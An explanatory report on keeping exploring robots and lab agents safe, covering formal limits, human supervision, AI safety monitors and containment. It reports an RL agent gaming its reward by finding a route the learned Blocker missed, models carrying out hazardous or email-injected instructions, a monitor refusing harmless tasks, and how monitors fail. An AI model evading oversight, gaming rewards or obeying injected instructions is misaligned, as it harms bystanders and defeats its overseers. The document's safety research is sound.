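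The proof replaces the known bound with the assumption that the real curve's roughness comes from the same probability distribution as the roughness of the random curves. If that is true, the real curve has only a 1 in 100 chance of being rougher than all of 99 random curves. A pendulum may well satisfy this assumption, but a mixture that is stable up to 70 °C and explosive above it probably does not, and no measurement below 70 °C would reveal the difference.

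Engineers can also measure the limit in a less dangerous experiment. A chemist can heat a gram of the mixture in a strong, closed instrument before anyone heats a litre, and a robot maker can test the brakes with nobody nearby. This works well for hazards that someone has thought to test, but those tests are safe because they are small or done in an empty room.

Mathematical limits work best for the machine itself. According to Robohub, engineers often know a robot's geometry and physics well enough to write its joint limits and fixed obstacles as formulas. They know much less about what the robot will touch, how a new mixture will react or what a person nearby will do next. A safety filter cannot check for a hazard that nobody has expressed as a limit.

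## The view that people must supervise the trials

On this view, a person must be able to stop, correct or take over every trial, because people recognize dangers that no formula covers. For example, a technician who sees a colleague's sleeve hanging near a moving gripper will stop the robot, even if nobody has written a rule about sleeves.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) based their definition of safety on human judgment. They called an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Nobody has to write a formula for "unacceptable", because the overseer decides in each case. A licensed driver oversees a learner driver in the same way.

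Supervision also produces training data. A robot that has learned only from demonstrations may grasp a cup slightly off-centre and reach a position that no demonstration included, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. If a person takes over at that moment, the recording shows how to recover from an error that this robot really makes. The robotics company Physical Intelligence describes training with such corrections in *π*0.6* (2025) and compares them to coaching. A supervisor's wages therefore pay for data as well as safety, which weakens the objection that supervision costs too much.

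### Four ways to supervise

A person can approve a trial before it starts, which suits laboratories where the procedure is written in advance. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot, and a person reviews them before the robot runs them. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, reports that results improved when an expert engineer worked with the system. But the expert still missed errors, including omitted stirring commands, cap settings for the wrong plate and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. Omitting a stirring command can also be dangerous, because heat can build up in an unstirred mixture.

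The system's results were less accurate when non-experts answered its questions than when it proceeded on its own. The tests covered five experiments on one machine, so they are not conclusive, but they suggest that approval is of little use from someone who cannot judge the procedure.

Another option is for a person to watch the trial with a hand on a stop button. The watcher can react to surprises that no plan reveals, provided the machine moves slowly enough. In one experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the overseer needed an average of 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, during which an arm moving at 1 m/s would travel 80 cm. Stopping also does not always make the situation safer. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, and an arm that freezes halfway through a pour keeps pouring.

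In a remote takeover, the person steers the robot out of trouble with the controls used for teleoperation. This can rescue a trial that a stop button would only interrupt, and the rescue becomes training data. But steering the robot takes more skill than pressing a button.

Finally, the agent can ask for help when it is unsure. ThriftyDAgger, one of the methods that *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews, decides when to ask based on how new and how risky a situation is. The person can do other things until the agent asks. But Saunders and colleagues warn that a rule for asking must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Current AI models are poor at detecting trouble. GPT-6 Astra's confidence figures in CAPEX would almost never have triggered a pause. In a test that *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites, the best of 13 AI judges scored only 0.77 at telling whether a robot had succeeded, on a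 scale where guessing scores 0.5.

### Training a program to replace the overseer

Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so Saunders and colleagues tried to train a replacement for the overseer. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, which does not take effect yet.
2. The overseer lets the action through or blocks it. In place of a blocked action, the overseer sends a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its reward.
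3. The computer records each proposed action and the overseer's decision.
4. A neural network, the Blocker, learns from these records to imitate the overseer, who then leaves. The Blocker stays on permanently.

They tried this on three Atari video games, with two of the researchers as overseers for about four and a half hours per game. Nothing in a video game is truly catastrophic, so they chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes. The agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. The overseer could prevent each outcome at the last moment without being good at the game.

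Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When an overseer and then a Blocker supervised them, the agents for Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophic action attempted by agents it had not seen during training, including one the researchers had rewarded for seeking out the forbidden zone.

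For comparison, the researchers let other agents carry out catastrophic actions and penalized them heavily afterwards. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. A neural network can forget old lessons as it learns new ones, and while an agent is avoiding catastrophes, it receives none of the penalties that taught it to avoid them. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, the probability that it would choose the forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent's good record is therefore a weak reason to stop supervising it.

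The method failed in Road Runner. Agents had found that they could die at the right moment to repeat the first level, where they scored more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. That position looked different from the others on screen, and the Blocker did not stop the agent. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

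The researchers checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and found that some were mislabeled. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker. This cut deaths to one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but there was still one every 10,000 frames, down from one every 500 before the correction.

A person would probably have noticed that a bird was standing in a corner where it would die. The main reason for having an overseer was to recognize new dangers, and the Blocker hadn't learned to do that. It had learned only the overseer's past decisions.

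### Why safer agents need more supervision

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how long a person would have to watch before a Blocker could take over:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation. The agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

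0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, the overseer would have needed 9.6 million seconds to collect the same 120 examples for teaching a program one simple rule. That is 111 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent explores many rooms and can fall off ledges, the researchers estimated at least a year.

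Suppose a robot arm completes 850 trials a day and a person needs to block one of them. By the same calculation, the person would have to watch the arm for 120 days to see 120 examples, and would have to react in time each day.

The researchers suggested several ways to reduce the overseer's work. An agent could seek out catastrophes early, while the overseer is there to block them, or the overseer could explain why an action is dangerous so that the Blocker learns from fewer examples. They did not expect their own version to work well outside simple games. But their agents started with no knowledge, while robot policies in 2026 start from large trained models and so need far fewer trials.

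### Robots that learn from corrections

Robotics researchers have made more progress using human corrections as training data. In DAgger, an early method, an expert says what to do in the situations that the learner gets into. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over. RLIF penalizes the robot when a takeover starts, so the robot learns to avoid whatever made the person step in, even if the correction was clumsy. HIL-SERL stores each correction both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience.

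Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, combined corrections with the robot's own practice in a method called Recap. The robot attempts a task while a person labels the outcome and sometimes takes over. A second network, the value function, then learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. Training software uses these estimates to score each action:

score = steps left before − steps taken − steps left after

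Suppose the robot has 100 steps to go. It takes ten steps to pick up part of a coffee machine at the wrong angle. The part will not fit, so the robot now has 130 steps to go. The score is 100 − 10 − 130 = −40, so the software marks the grasp as bad, even though the robot will fail only later. If only 85 steps remained, the score would be +5 and the software would mark the grasp as good. The policy trains on all the actions with their marks, and when it runs, the software prompts it to choose good ones.

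On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours and assembled boxes for a factory. Physical Intelligence reports success rates above 90 percent. These are the company's own tests, and they measure whether the robot finished the task, so a failure that burned someone's hand would count the same as one that dropped a cup.

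Later results suggest that robots may need less supervision but also become harder to supervise. Physical Intelligence added data from Weave, a partner whose robots fold laundry, to a model's early training. Interventions per load then fell by 50 percent and repeated missed grasps by 42 percent, so one person could look after about twice as many robots. But Physical Intelligence also describes a method that adapts a robot within a few hours, makes the most precise stages of a task up to three times as fast and can exceed the speed of human teleoperation. A supervisor has less time to stop such a robot and may not be able to demonstrate a better movement.

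Physical Intelligence acknowledges that the value of corrections depends on how well a person chooses when to take over and acts once in control. It adds that corrections work well for obvious mistakes, but that the robot has to learn finer improvements from practice. This is encouraging for safety if the dangerous mistakes are obvious.

The two purposes of supervision can conflict. A supervisor has to let the robot make its mistake in order to give a useful correction, but should step in before the mistake to protect a bystander. Waiting is fine when a robot folds a shirt badly, but when it carries boiling water, the supervisor has to step in early and the team loses some of the data.

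*UniIntervene++* moves much of the supervisor's job to software. An intervention agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, and it learns alongside the robot's policy. People remain only as a backstop, and with less to do they will find it harder to stay alert.

### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest record of failed supervision during real-world testing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

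| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle but does not predict that she will cross the car's path | Still looking down |
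| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

Every time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also could not represent a pedestrian's intention to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered pedestrians who did this, and their training covered such encounters. The operators therefore knew about a danger that the engineers had left out of the software, as supporters of supervision would expect.

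Uber had disabled or restricted two kinds of emergency braking. Its own software paused for a second before any hard braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to reduce the force of the impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

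Only the operator was left to intervene, and she received no warning when the software began its one-second pause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

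The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed the company. Uber's test division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed the operators but seldom checked the recordings. When managers checked, over about ten months, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using a phone. The NTSB also listed as factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

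The operator's behaviour was extreme, but the underlying problem is common. The NTSB cites research on automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying proper attention to a machine that usually works. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, and this operator had already completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. As a robot improves, its supervisor is therefore likely to become less attentive, and collecting the examples that a Blocker would need also takes longer.

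Uber later strengthened its supervision by putting a second operator back in each car and limiting time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A camera alerted the operator and a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and limited test speeds to 25 mph. It had previously weakened the automatic braking because a person was there to intervene, but that person had come to rely on the car. A laboratory could likewise keep its automatic limits active even when someone is watching.

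### When the supervisor causes the accident

Taking over can also cause an accident. Potter points to a Tesla Optimus humanoid that collapsed after a mistake by its teleoperator.

The NTSB describes one of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded with its software in control. An oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. The operator may still have avoided a much worse head-on collision. But someone who takes control in an emergency has only seconds to choose a movement, and wasn't driving a moment before.

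These cases suggest that a safety filter should check the supervisor's commands as well as the agent's, though they do not show how often takeovers go wrong. If an arm may not exceed 0.6 m/s near a person, that limit should still apply when a teleoperator moves the controls by accident. The stop button needs to work whether the agent or the supervisor is in control.

### How many harmless trials are enough

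Sooner or later, a team will want to supervise a robot less because it has caused no harm so far. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The probability of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the highest plausible value of p is the one at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

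(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the probability of harm after 850 harmless trials could still be as high as 3 ÷ 850 = 0.35 percent, or one trial in 283. At that rate, a fleet of 50 robots that each ran 850 trials a day would cause harm about 150 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 850 trials are too few to show that.

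A trial that a person rescued does not count as harmless, because it might have ended badly without the rescue. If the team counts three rescues among the 850 trials as failures, the upper limit rises to about 0.9 percent.

The trials also have to include the danger being assessed. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and none of the earlier incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. The rule of three would put the chance of hitting one at no more than 0.006 percent per trip. But few of those trips can have involved someone crossing in front of the car at night. If one in a hundred did, only 500 trips tested the software on that danger, and the upper limit was 0.6 percent per encounter.

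Exploration weakens the rule further, because its purpose is to change the policy. If the robot completes 850 harmless trials on Monday and trains overnight, those trials tested a policy it no longer runs on Tuesday. If the software updates the policy every 50 trials, only the latest 50 test the current version, and the upper limit is 6 percent. A small update may leave most behaviour unchanged, so the older trials still have some value as evidence. But the agent in Pong shows that the probability of a forbidden action can still change greatly after a learner appears to have mastered its task.

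The agent also looks for trials that differ from earlier ones. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that can perform tasks absent from its training data, such as using new kitchen appliances. Such a robot's harmless record with a toaster is weak evidence that it will use a deep fryer safely.

To use the rule, a team therefore has to freeze the policy, test it under the conditions in which it will work, and restart the count after every significant change. This is practical for a finished product, but a robot that learns all day may never reach a count high enough to justify less supervision.

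### How many robots one person can attend

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a robot that needs very little human help. The system tests finished policies on small robot arms that open drawers, move a plastic eggplant and fold cloth. A trained model judges success, and a learned policy resets the scene. Software confines the arm to a permitted region, limits the force of its joints and restarts motors that fail. If repeated attempts to fix a problem fail, the system messages a person on call.

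In one 24-hour run, a single robot arm completed about 850 trials and needed human help three times, either to put objects back in place or to lift the arm after it had fallen onto the table. Zhou and colleagues assumed that each intervention took one minute, and calculated that the run required three minutes of human work instead of about 16 hours.

Three calls in 24 hours is one per eight-hour shift. A shift has 480 minutes, so the number of robots that one person could attend depends on how long each call takes, including the time to notice the message and walk to the robot:

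| Minutes per call | Robots, if the person is busy all the time | Robots, if the person is busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 240 |
| 5 | 96 | 48 |
| 30 | 16 | 8 |

The last column is more realistic because calls come at random, and a person who is busy all the time would fall further and further behind. Five minutes per call and 48 robots per person seems a reasonable estimate for a well-organized room of small arms. Robots that move around need more help. The library robot at Stanford needed 26 interventions in about 40 hours of scanning, roughly five times the rate of the AutoEval arm, so one person could attend to only nine or ten such robots.

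With 48 arms, however, the person mainly does repairs. Answering the robots' calls for help takes half the shift, which leaves five minutes to watch each robot. Each robot completes about 283 trials per shift, and the person sees roughly three of them. The rest go unwatched unless the robot calls for help, so the person can no longer spot dangers that the software was not designed to detect.

Some failures do not trigger a call for human help. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials with the eggplant and found three in which the reset had failed and the system wrongly recorded a success. In many others, the arm hit its surroundings hard enough to make a motor fail. The system restarted the motor, repeated the trial and left the failed attempt out of the success rate. Leaving out those attempts is sensible for comparing policies, but a safety supervisor would want to see every collision.

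The robots also wear during long runs. When Zhou and colleagues tested one unchanged policy for 11 hours, its results got worse after about eight. They attribute the decline to overheating motors and now pause the arms for 20 minutes every six hours. A human supervisor might have noticed the overheating sooner.

Most of the training data from corrections is lost too. A person who arrives after a failure and puts the eggplant back in the sink has not shown the robot how to avoid dropping it. To record that correction, someone has to be at the controls when the grasp starts to slip.

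Zhou and colleagues assumed in their calculations that help would take 30 minutes to arrive during the day and eight hours at night. Such delays are acceptable when an eggplant has fallen on the floor, but help would come too late to protect against a fire if the arm were heating a solvent.

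## The view that AI models can screen and watch the trials

A person who looks after 48 robot arms sees about one trial in a hundred, but an AI model can watch every one. Supporters of this view want a model to check each proposed trial, reject dangerous ones and stop any that start to go wrong.

A model can also recognize dangers that engineers have not turned into formulas. A safety filter can keep an arm from hitting a bowl of water and still let it lower a phone into the bowl, because the filter has no information about what water does to a phone. A model trained on text and images has that information. Its checks are also cheap, at about half a cent per robot task according to *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). At that price, checking the roughly 13,600 trials that 48 arms complete in an eight-hour shift would cost about $70.

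Screening a trial before it starts is easier than watching one in progress. A robot arm can wait 20 seconds while a screening model decides, but the model sees only the plan and the scene as it is before the trial. If a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the arm is carrying a dumbbell towards it, only a model that is watching can stop the arm, and it has to do so before the gripper opens.

### AutoRT's written rules

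Google DeepMind's AutoRT, from 2024, was an early attempt to let models propose and screen trials for a fleet of robots. A robot drove around an office building while a vision-language model described the objects in front of it. A language model then suggested tasks involving those objects, such as wiping a table with a sponge.

The language model's instructions included a "robot constitution", a list of rules. Some came from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, such as the rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Others ruled out tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, or that needed more than the robot's one arm. A further check sorted the suggested tasks into those the robot could try alone, those that needed a person's help and those to reject.

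Over seven months, AutoRT ran 52 robots, up to 20 at once, and collected 77,000 trials of 6,650 different tasks. Besides giving the robots written rules, Google made each one stop automatically if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold, and had a supervisor with a physical off switch keep every active robot in sight. One person supervised three to five robots, so the system saved much less human attention than its supporters now hope for. The trials also do not show how safe the robots would have been with the written rules alone.

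AutoRT's rules were easy to apply because they excluded whole categories of tasks. A model only has to recognize a knife to reject a task that involves one. But a robot that follows such a rule never learns to use a knife, and a laboratory can't ban every dangerous chemical.

### Asking the model first

Google DeepMind followed AutoRT with ASIMOV, a set of tests of whether models recognize dangerous or undesirable situations. It drew some tests from hospital injury reports and created others by altering pictures of real scenes. In the results published in 2025, the best score was 84.3 percent agreement with human judgments, which the model achieved using rules that another program had generated and revised. These rules worked better than rules written by people. The remaining disagreements are too frequent for a model that screens thousands of trials a day. The tests are also easier than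 screening real trials, because each question makes it clear that there is something to judge.

When Google released Gemini Robotics 1.5 in 2025, it described a model that assesses whether an action is safe before taking it, backed by separate systems on the robot that prevent collisions.

Asking a model whether it would carry out a hazardous instruction may make it much more likely to refuse. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical arm by choosing its joint positions. It refused none of 15 hazardous instructions and completed the harmful action in four trials. When the tester instead showed it the same starting images and asked whether it would carry out each instruction, it declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless ones. The sample is small, but this is a strong argument for a separate screening step, because the model could recognize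 the danger when asked but did not refuse while controlling the arm.

### Three checks during one task

LEASH turns this idea into a system that checks a task at three points:

- The task gate compares the instruction with the current camera images. Only this gate can end the task.
- The action gate checks each movement or longer skill before it runs.
- The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the robot opens its gripper or pours, in case the scene has changed.

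At each gate, a reviewing model gives the proposal a safety score between 0 and 1, and the software allows the proposal only if the score is above a threshold. If the action or commit gate rejects a proposal, the model controlling the robot has to propose something else. In one example, the action gate blocked a route that would have carried a cup of water over a laptop, and the robot took a detour. The controlling model and the gates use the same written safety rules.

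Zhu and colleagues first tried GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer, but it took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needs ten or more checks. They switched to Jev, a model that returns only a score. With Jev, the average simulated task took 249 seconds instead of 245.

The tests of LEASH covered 92 simulated tasks, with three runs each, and 13 physical tasks, with one run each. People judged the outcomes and counted some near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

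| Model controlling the robot | Simulated runs with harm: without LEASH, with LEASH | Physical runs with harm: without LEASH, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2%, 0% | 2 of 13, 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5%, 1.4% | 5 of 13, 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1%, 5.8% | 2 of 13, 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 13, 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2%, 12.7% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 of 13, 5 of 13 |

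This is some of the best evidence for the view. On the physical robot, the first four models in the table caused harm in 12 of 52 runs without LEASH and in none of 52 with it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true rate of harm with LEASH could still be about 6 percent. Zhu and colleagues built most of the tasks around a hazard, so harm should be rarer in ordinary work.

It is less clear how much the gates contributed. LEASH also gives the safety rules to the controlling model, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules without the gates. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals, and the controlling model refused the rest. Models that followed the rules poorly, such as GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, still caused a good deal of harm. The system therefore offers the least protection when the controlling model is careless and a laboratory most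 needs protection.

One result suggests that models are better at judging actions than at choosing them. GPT-6 Luna caused harm in 61 percent of simulated runs when it controlled the robot. When it reviewed GPT-6 Astra's proposals instead, none of the 276 runs ended in harm. But part of this difference is due to GPT-6 Astra proposing fewer dangerous actions than GPT-6 Luna.

The four models that caused no physical harm with LEASH each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. They all failed the other two, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and passing someone a knife, and in many runs they never started the movement. Refusing to move a cleaver near a hand is sensible, but it means the zeros in the table do not show that these models can handle blades safely around people.

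### Harmless requests in dangerous scenes

An exploring agent will usually have a harmless goal, so its overseer has to notice when the surroundings make that goal dangerous. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether coding agents notice such dangers on their own. Their benchmark, ArmedAgent, has 36 tasks in settings such as an office and a laboratory. One task involves turning on an induction cooker, which is routine unless the pot on it is empty. In another, a switch powers a soldering iron resting on a wooden desk.

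GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra controlled a simulated arm through OpenAI's Codex. None of them declined a task or asked for confirmation. Between 72 and 94 percent of runs ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and its settings, and in the rest the model tried to do the task and failed. Hostile instructions, whether given by the user or hidden in material such as an email, led to unsafe outcomes in at least half of the runs at every setting.

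The reported percentages imply that 17 of the tasks were harmless requests and that each model tried each of them once per setting:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Harmless requests that ended unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 12 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 13 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 16 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Not stated | 17 of 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Not stated | 14 of 17 |

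GPT-6 Astra caused more harm when it reasoned for longer. Across all the tasks, the rate of harm rose from 72 to 94 percent. On the harmless requests alone, low and high effort differed by only four tasks, which could be chance. The model never refused at any setting, so the extra reasoning seems to have made it better at completing tasks without making it more cautious.

Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a physical arm with GPT-6 Astra, and all five ended in harm. In one, the instruction was to wipe "the green object" with a cloth. The object was a bare computer memory module and the cloth was visibly wet, but the arm wiped it anyway. In another, the arm spilled water over a memory module. According to the paper's text, the request was to carry a cup across the workspace, but according to a caption, it was to pour the liquid onto the circuit board, which would not be a harmless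 request. That leaves one clear physical case of a harmless request that went wrong. Sun and Zhang treat the physical trials as proof that such accidents can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

These results are a strong reason not to rely on the acting model alone to notice danger. They are weaker evidence against a separate reviewer, because Sun and Zhang did not test one. The rates also differ greatly from those in LEASH, where GPT-6 Astra caused harm in only 11 percent of simulated runs without the gates. The tasks and control software differed, so neither figure is a general rate of harm for the model.

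### Actions that damaged the robot

A model can understand a task and still move the robot dangerously. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, first tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation, where it chose the target positions for two robot arms. It succeeded in 22 percent of 2,100 trials, ahead of all 40 specialized robot policies on a public leaderboard. It was good at tasks that depended on meaning, such as arranging numbers, but poor at tasks that required precision. In one trial, it knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next one.

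The researchers then moved to physical robots but stopped before completing the planned tests, after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly commanded unreasonable or unsafe movements. Some of these damaged the hardware, but nobody was injured. Zhang and colleagues had the impression from selected trials, though they did not measure it, that the model interpreted the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

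In the simulated tests, the software between the model and the robot rejected targets that were out of range or unreachable, but it did not guarantee a collision-free path. A screening model that read only the request would not have prevented collisions, because a request to stack blocks looks harmless. A model that checked each movement might have caught some of them, but it would have had to predict where the arm would go. On Zhu and colleagues' physical robot, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 both struck the table, and Grok 4.7 also hit a camera. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Luna from the physical tests to protect the robot and its operators. For preventing collisions like these, a hand-written limit on position or force is likely to be more dependable than screening by a model.

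### Watching a laboratory

A model can also watch the people and surroundings in a laboratory. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system built for a laboratory at the University of Liverpool with three mobile robots. The system uses ordinary cameras to find people who have collapsed or are not wearing a lab coat, and infrared cameras to find overheating equipment. When it detects a problem, it can warn people through a loudspeaker, message staff and move the robots out of the way.

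The paper reports 88 percent accuracy at spotting hazards and 95 percent at deciding where the robots should go. The researchers measured both accuracies on recordings and simulated events, because starting a fire or having someone lie down near the robots would have been unsafe.

The 95 percent figure depends on help from ordinary software. Before the model chose the robots' positions from a list, a program drew safety zones around people and hazards and removed every position inside them. Without any list, the models succeeded in only two to six of ten attempts and sometimes sent robots towards the fire. Even with the filtered list, one of the two main models succeeded in only eight of 20 attempts after a simulated accident. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that such models are "not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions", although they may be useful for alerting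 people. The study used small models that are well behind those of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Their system is also slow. The infrared camera can report a high temperature in 0.3 seconds, but the image models usually took two to 13 seconds, and up to 18 when several people were in view. That is fast enough to notice a person on the floor, but a solvent fire can spread before the robots have moved.

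*PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave a mobile laboratory robot cameras and gas sensors. A small neural network checks camera images of the floor in front of the robot or the rack it is about to pick up, while the gas sensors measure solvent vapour. If either detects a possible hazard, a second image model tries to identify it. The robot continues if this shows there is no danger, and otherwise waits for a person's permission.

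PREVENT made no mistakes in 60 runs, half of them with staged hazards such as spills and broken glass. With only 30 runs of each kind, the true rates of misses and false alarms could each still be almost 10 percent. The components did worse on their own. The gas sensors were right 88 to 90 percent of the time, and isopropanol vapour often stayed below the alarm threshold. The combination worked because a camera can see a spill that the gas sensor misses, and the sensor can detect a spill hidden under a sheet of paper.

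But Veeramani and colleagues had trained the image models on 5,003 pictures of the same three tasks. Without that training, the second image model's accuracy fell from at least 90 percent to between 40 and 63 percent. A new task would therefore need new pictures, which is a serious weakness when an agent keeps inventing new experiments. The checks also lengthened hazard-free runs by 8 to 57 percent, depending on the task.

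Neither system checks whether the chemistry itself is dangerous. LabSafety Bench tests models' knowledge of such dangers with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. In its published results, no model scored above 70 percent on identifying the hazards in a scenario, though some did well on the multiple-choice questions. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would miss.

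Models may work best alongside written rules. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes AEGIS, a program that checks instructions for liquid-handling robots. Missed errors and false alarms both lower a checker's score, and a perfect score is 1. On 24 procedures, rules alone scored 0.74, language models alone scored between 0.79 and 0.91, and the best combination of the two scored 0.97.

### The price of false alarms

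A monitor can prevent every accident by stopping every trial, so a lack of accidents does not show that it works well. In simulated tests by Zhu and colleagues, a commercial robot-control service called the Dream API caused no harm but completed only 28 percent of the tasks safely. It would not put down an empty plate after the input mentioned a peanut allergy.

Even a monitor that misses nothing can lower the success rate if it gives too many false alarms. Suppose a robot fails in 10 percent of trials, the monitor detects every failure, and stopping the robot rescues one failure in four. The monitor then adds 2.5 percentage points to the success rate. If each false alarm ruins a trial that would have succeeded, and a is the false-alarm rate, the monitor breaks even when:

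0.9 × a = 0.1 × 0.25, so a ≈ 2.8 percent

At a false-alarm rate of 7 percent, it would ruin 6.3 percent of all trials and rescue only 2.5 percent.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a model checks each harmless task ten times, and each check independently has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt nearly 10 percent of those tasks (1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6 percent).

Task success is a reasonable measure when the worst outcome is a dropped sponge, but it can't show whether a monitor is worth having when people can get hurt, because it counts a burned hand as one failed trial. Suppose a false alarm costs $10 in lost robot time and an injury costs $100,000. If one trial in 100,000 would injure someone and the monitor prevents all such injuries, it pays for itself at any false-alarm rate below 10 percent. A monitor with a 7 percent false-alarm rate could therefore lower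 task success and still be worth using.

Human attention may set a tighter limit. If a person has to check every alarm, a 2 percent false-alarm rate across 13,600 trials means 272 checks per shift. At five minutes each, the checks would take almost 23 hours. A person who spends half the shift on repairs has time for only 48 checks, so the false-alarm rate could be at most about 0.35 percent.

The models in Chemist Eye were far from that rate. In pictures with several people, the larger of the two main models recognized 98 percent of those with someone lying down but misjudged 25 percent of those with no one lying down. A much faster program that tracks body posture misjudged only 2 percent of the latter but missed 37 percent of the people on the floor.

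False alarms can also lead to accidents, because people who receive hundreds of them may start to ignore the alarms or weaken the monitor. Uber used a one-second braking pause as a precaution against false alarms, and the pause delayed the car's response in Tempe.

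## The view that the site must be contained and licensed

Supporters of containment assume that filters, human supervisors and AI monitors will one day fail to stop a bad trial in time. They therefore work out how much harm the worst trial could do, then arrange the place, the materials and the agent's permissions to keep that harm small. For example, if a robot arm is given only cold water to pour, it cannot scald anyone, however badly it moves.

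Containing the site suits exploration mainly because it requires less prediction. A chemist who doesn't know how a new mixture will behave can often still estimate the most energy it could release. If that is 500 joules per millilitre, one millilitre could warm half a cup of water by about one degree, and a litre could release a thousand times as much energy. Larger vessels also cool less easily. A flask ten times as wide as a vial of the same shape holds 1,000 times as much mixture but has only 100 times the surface to lose heat through.

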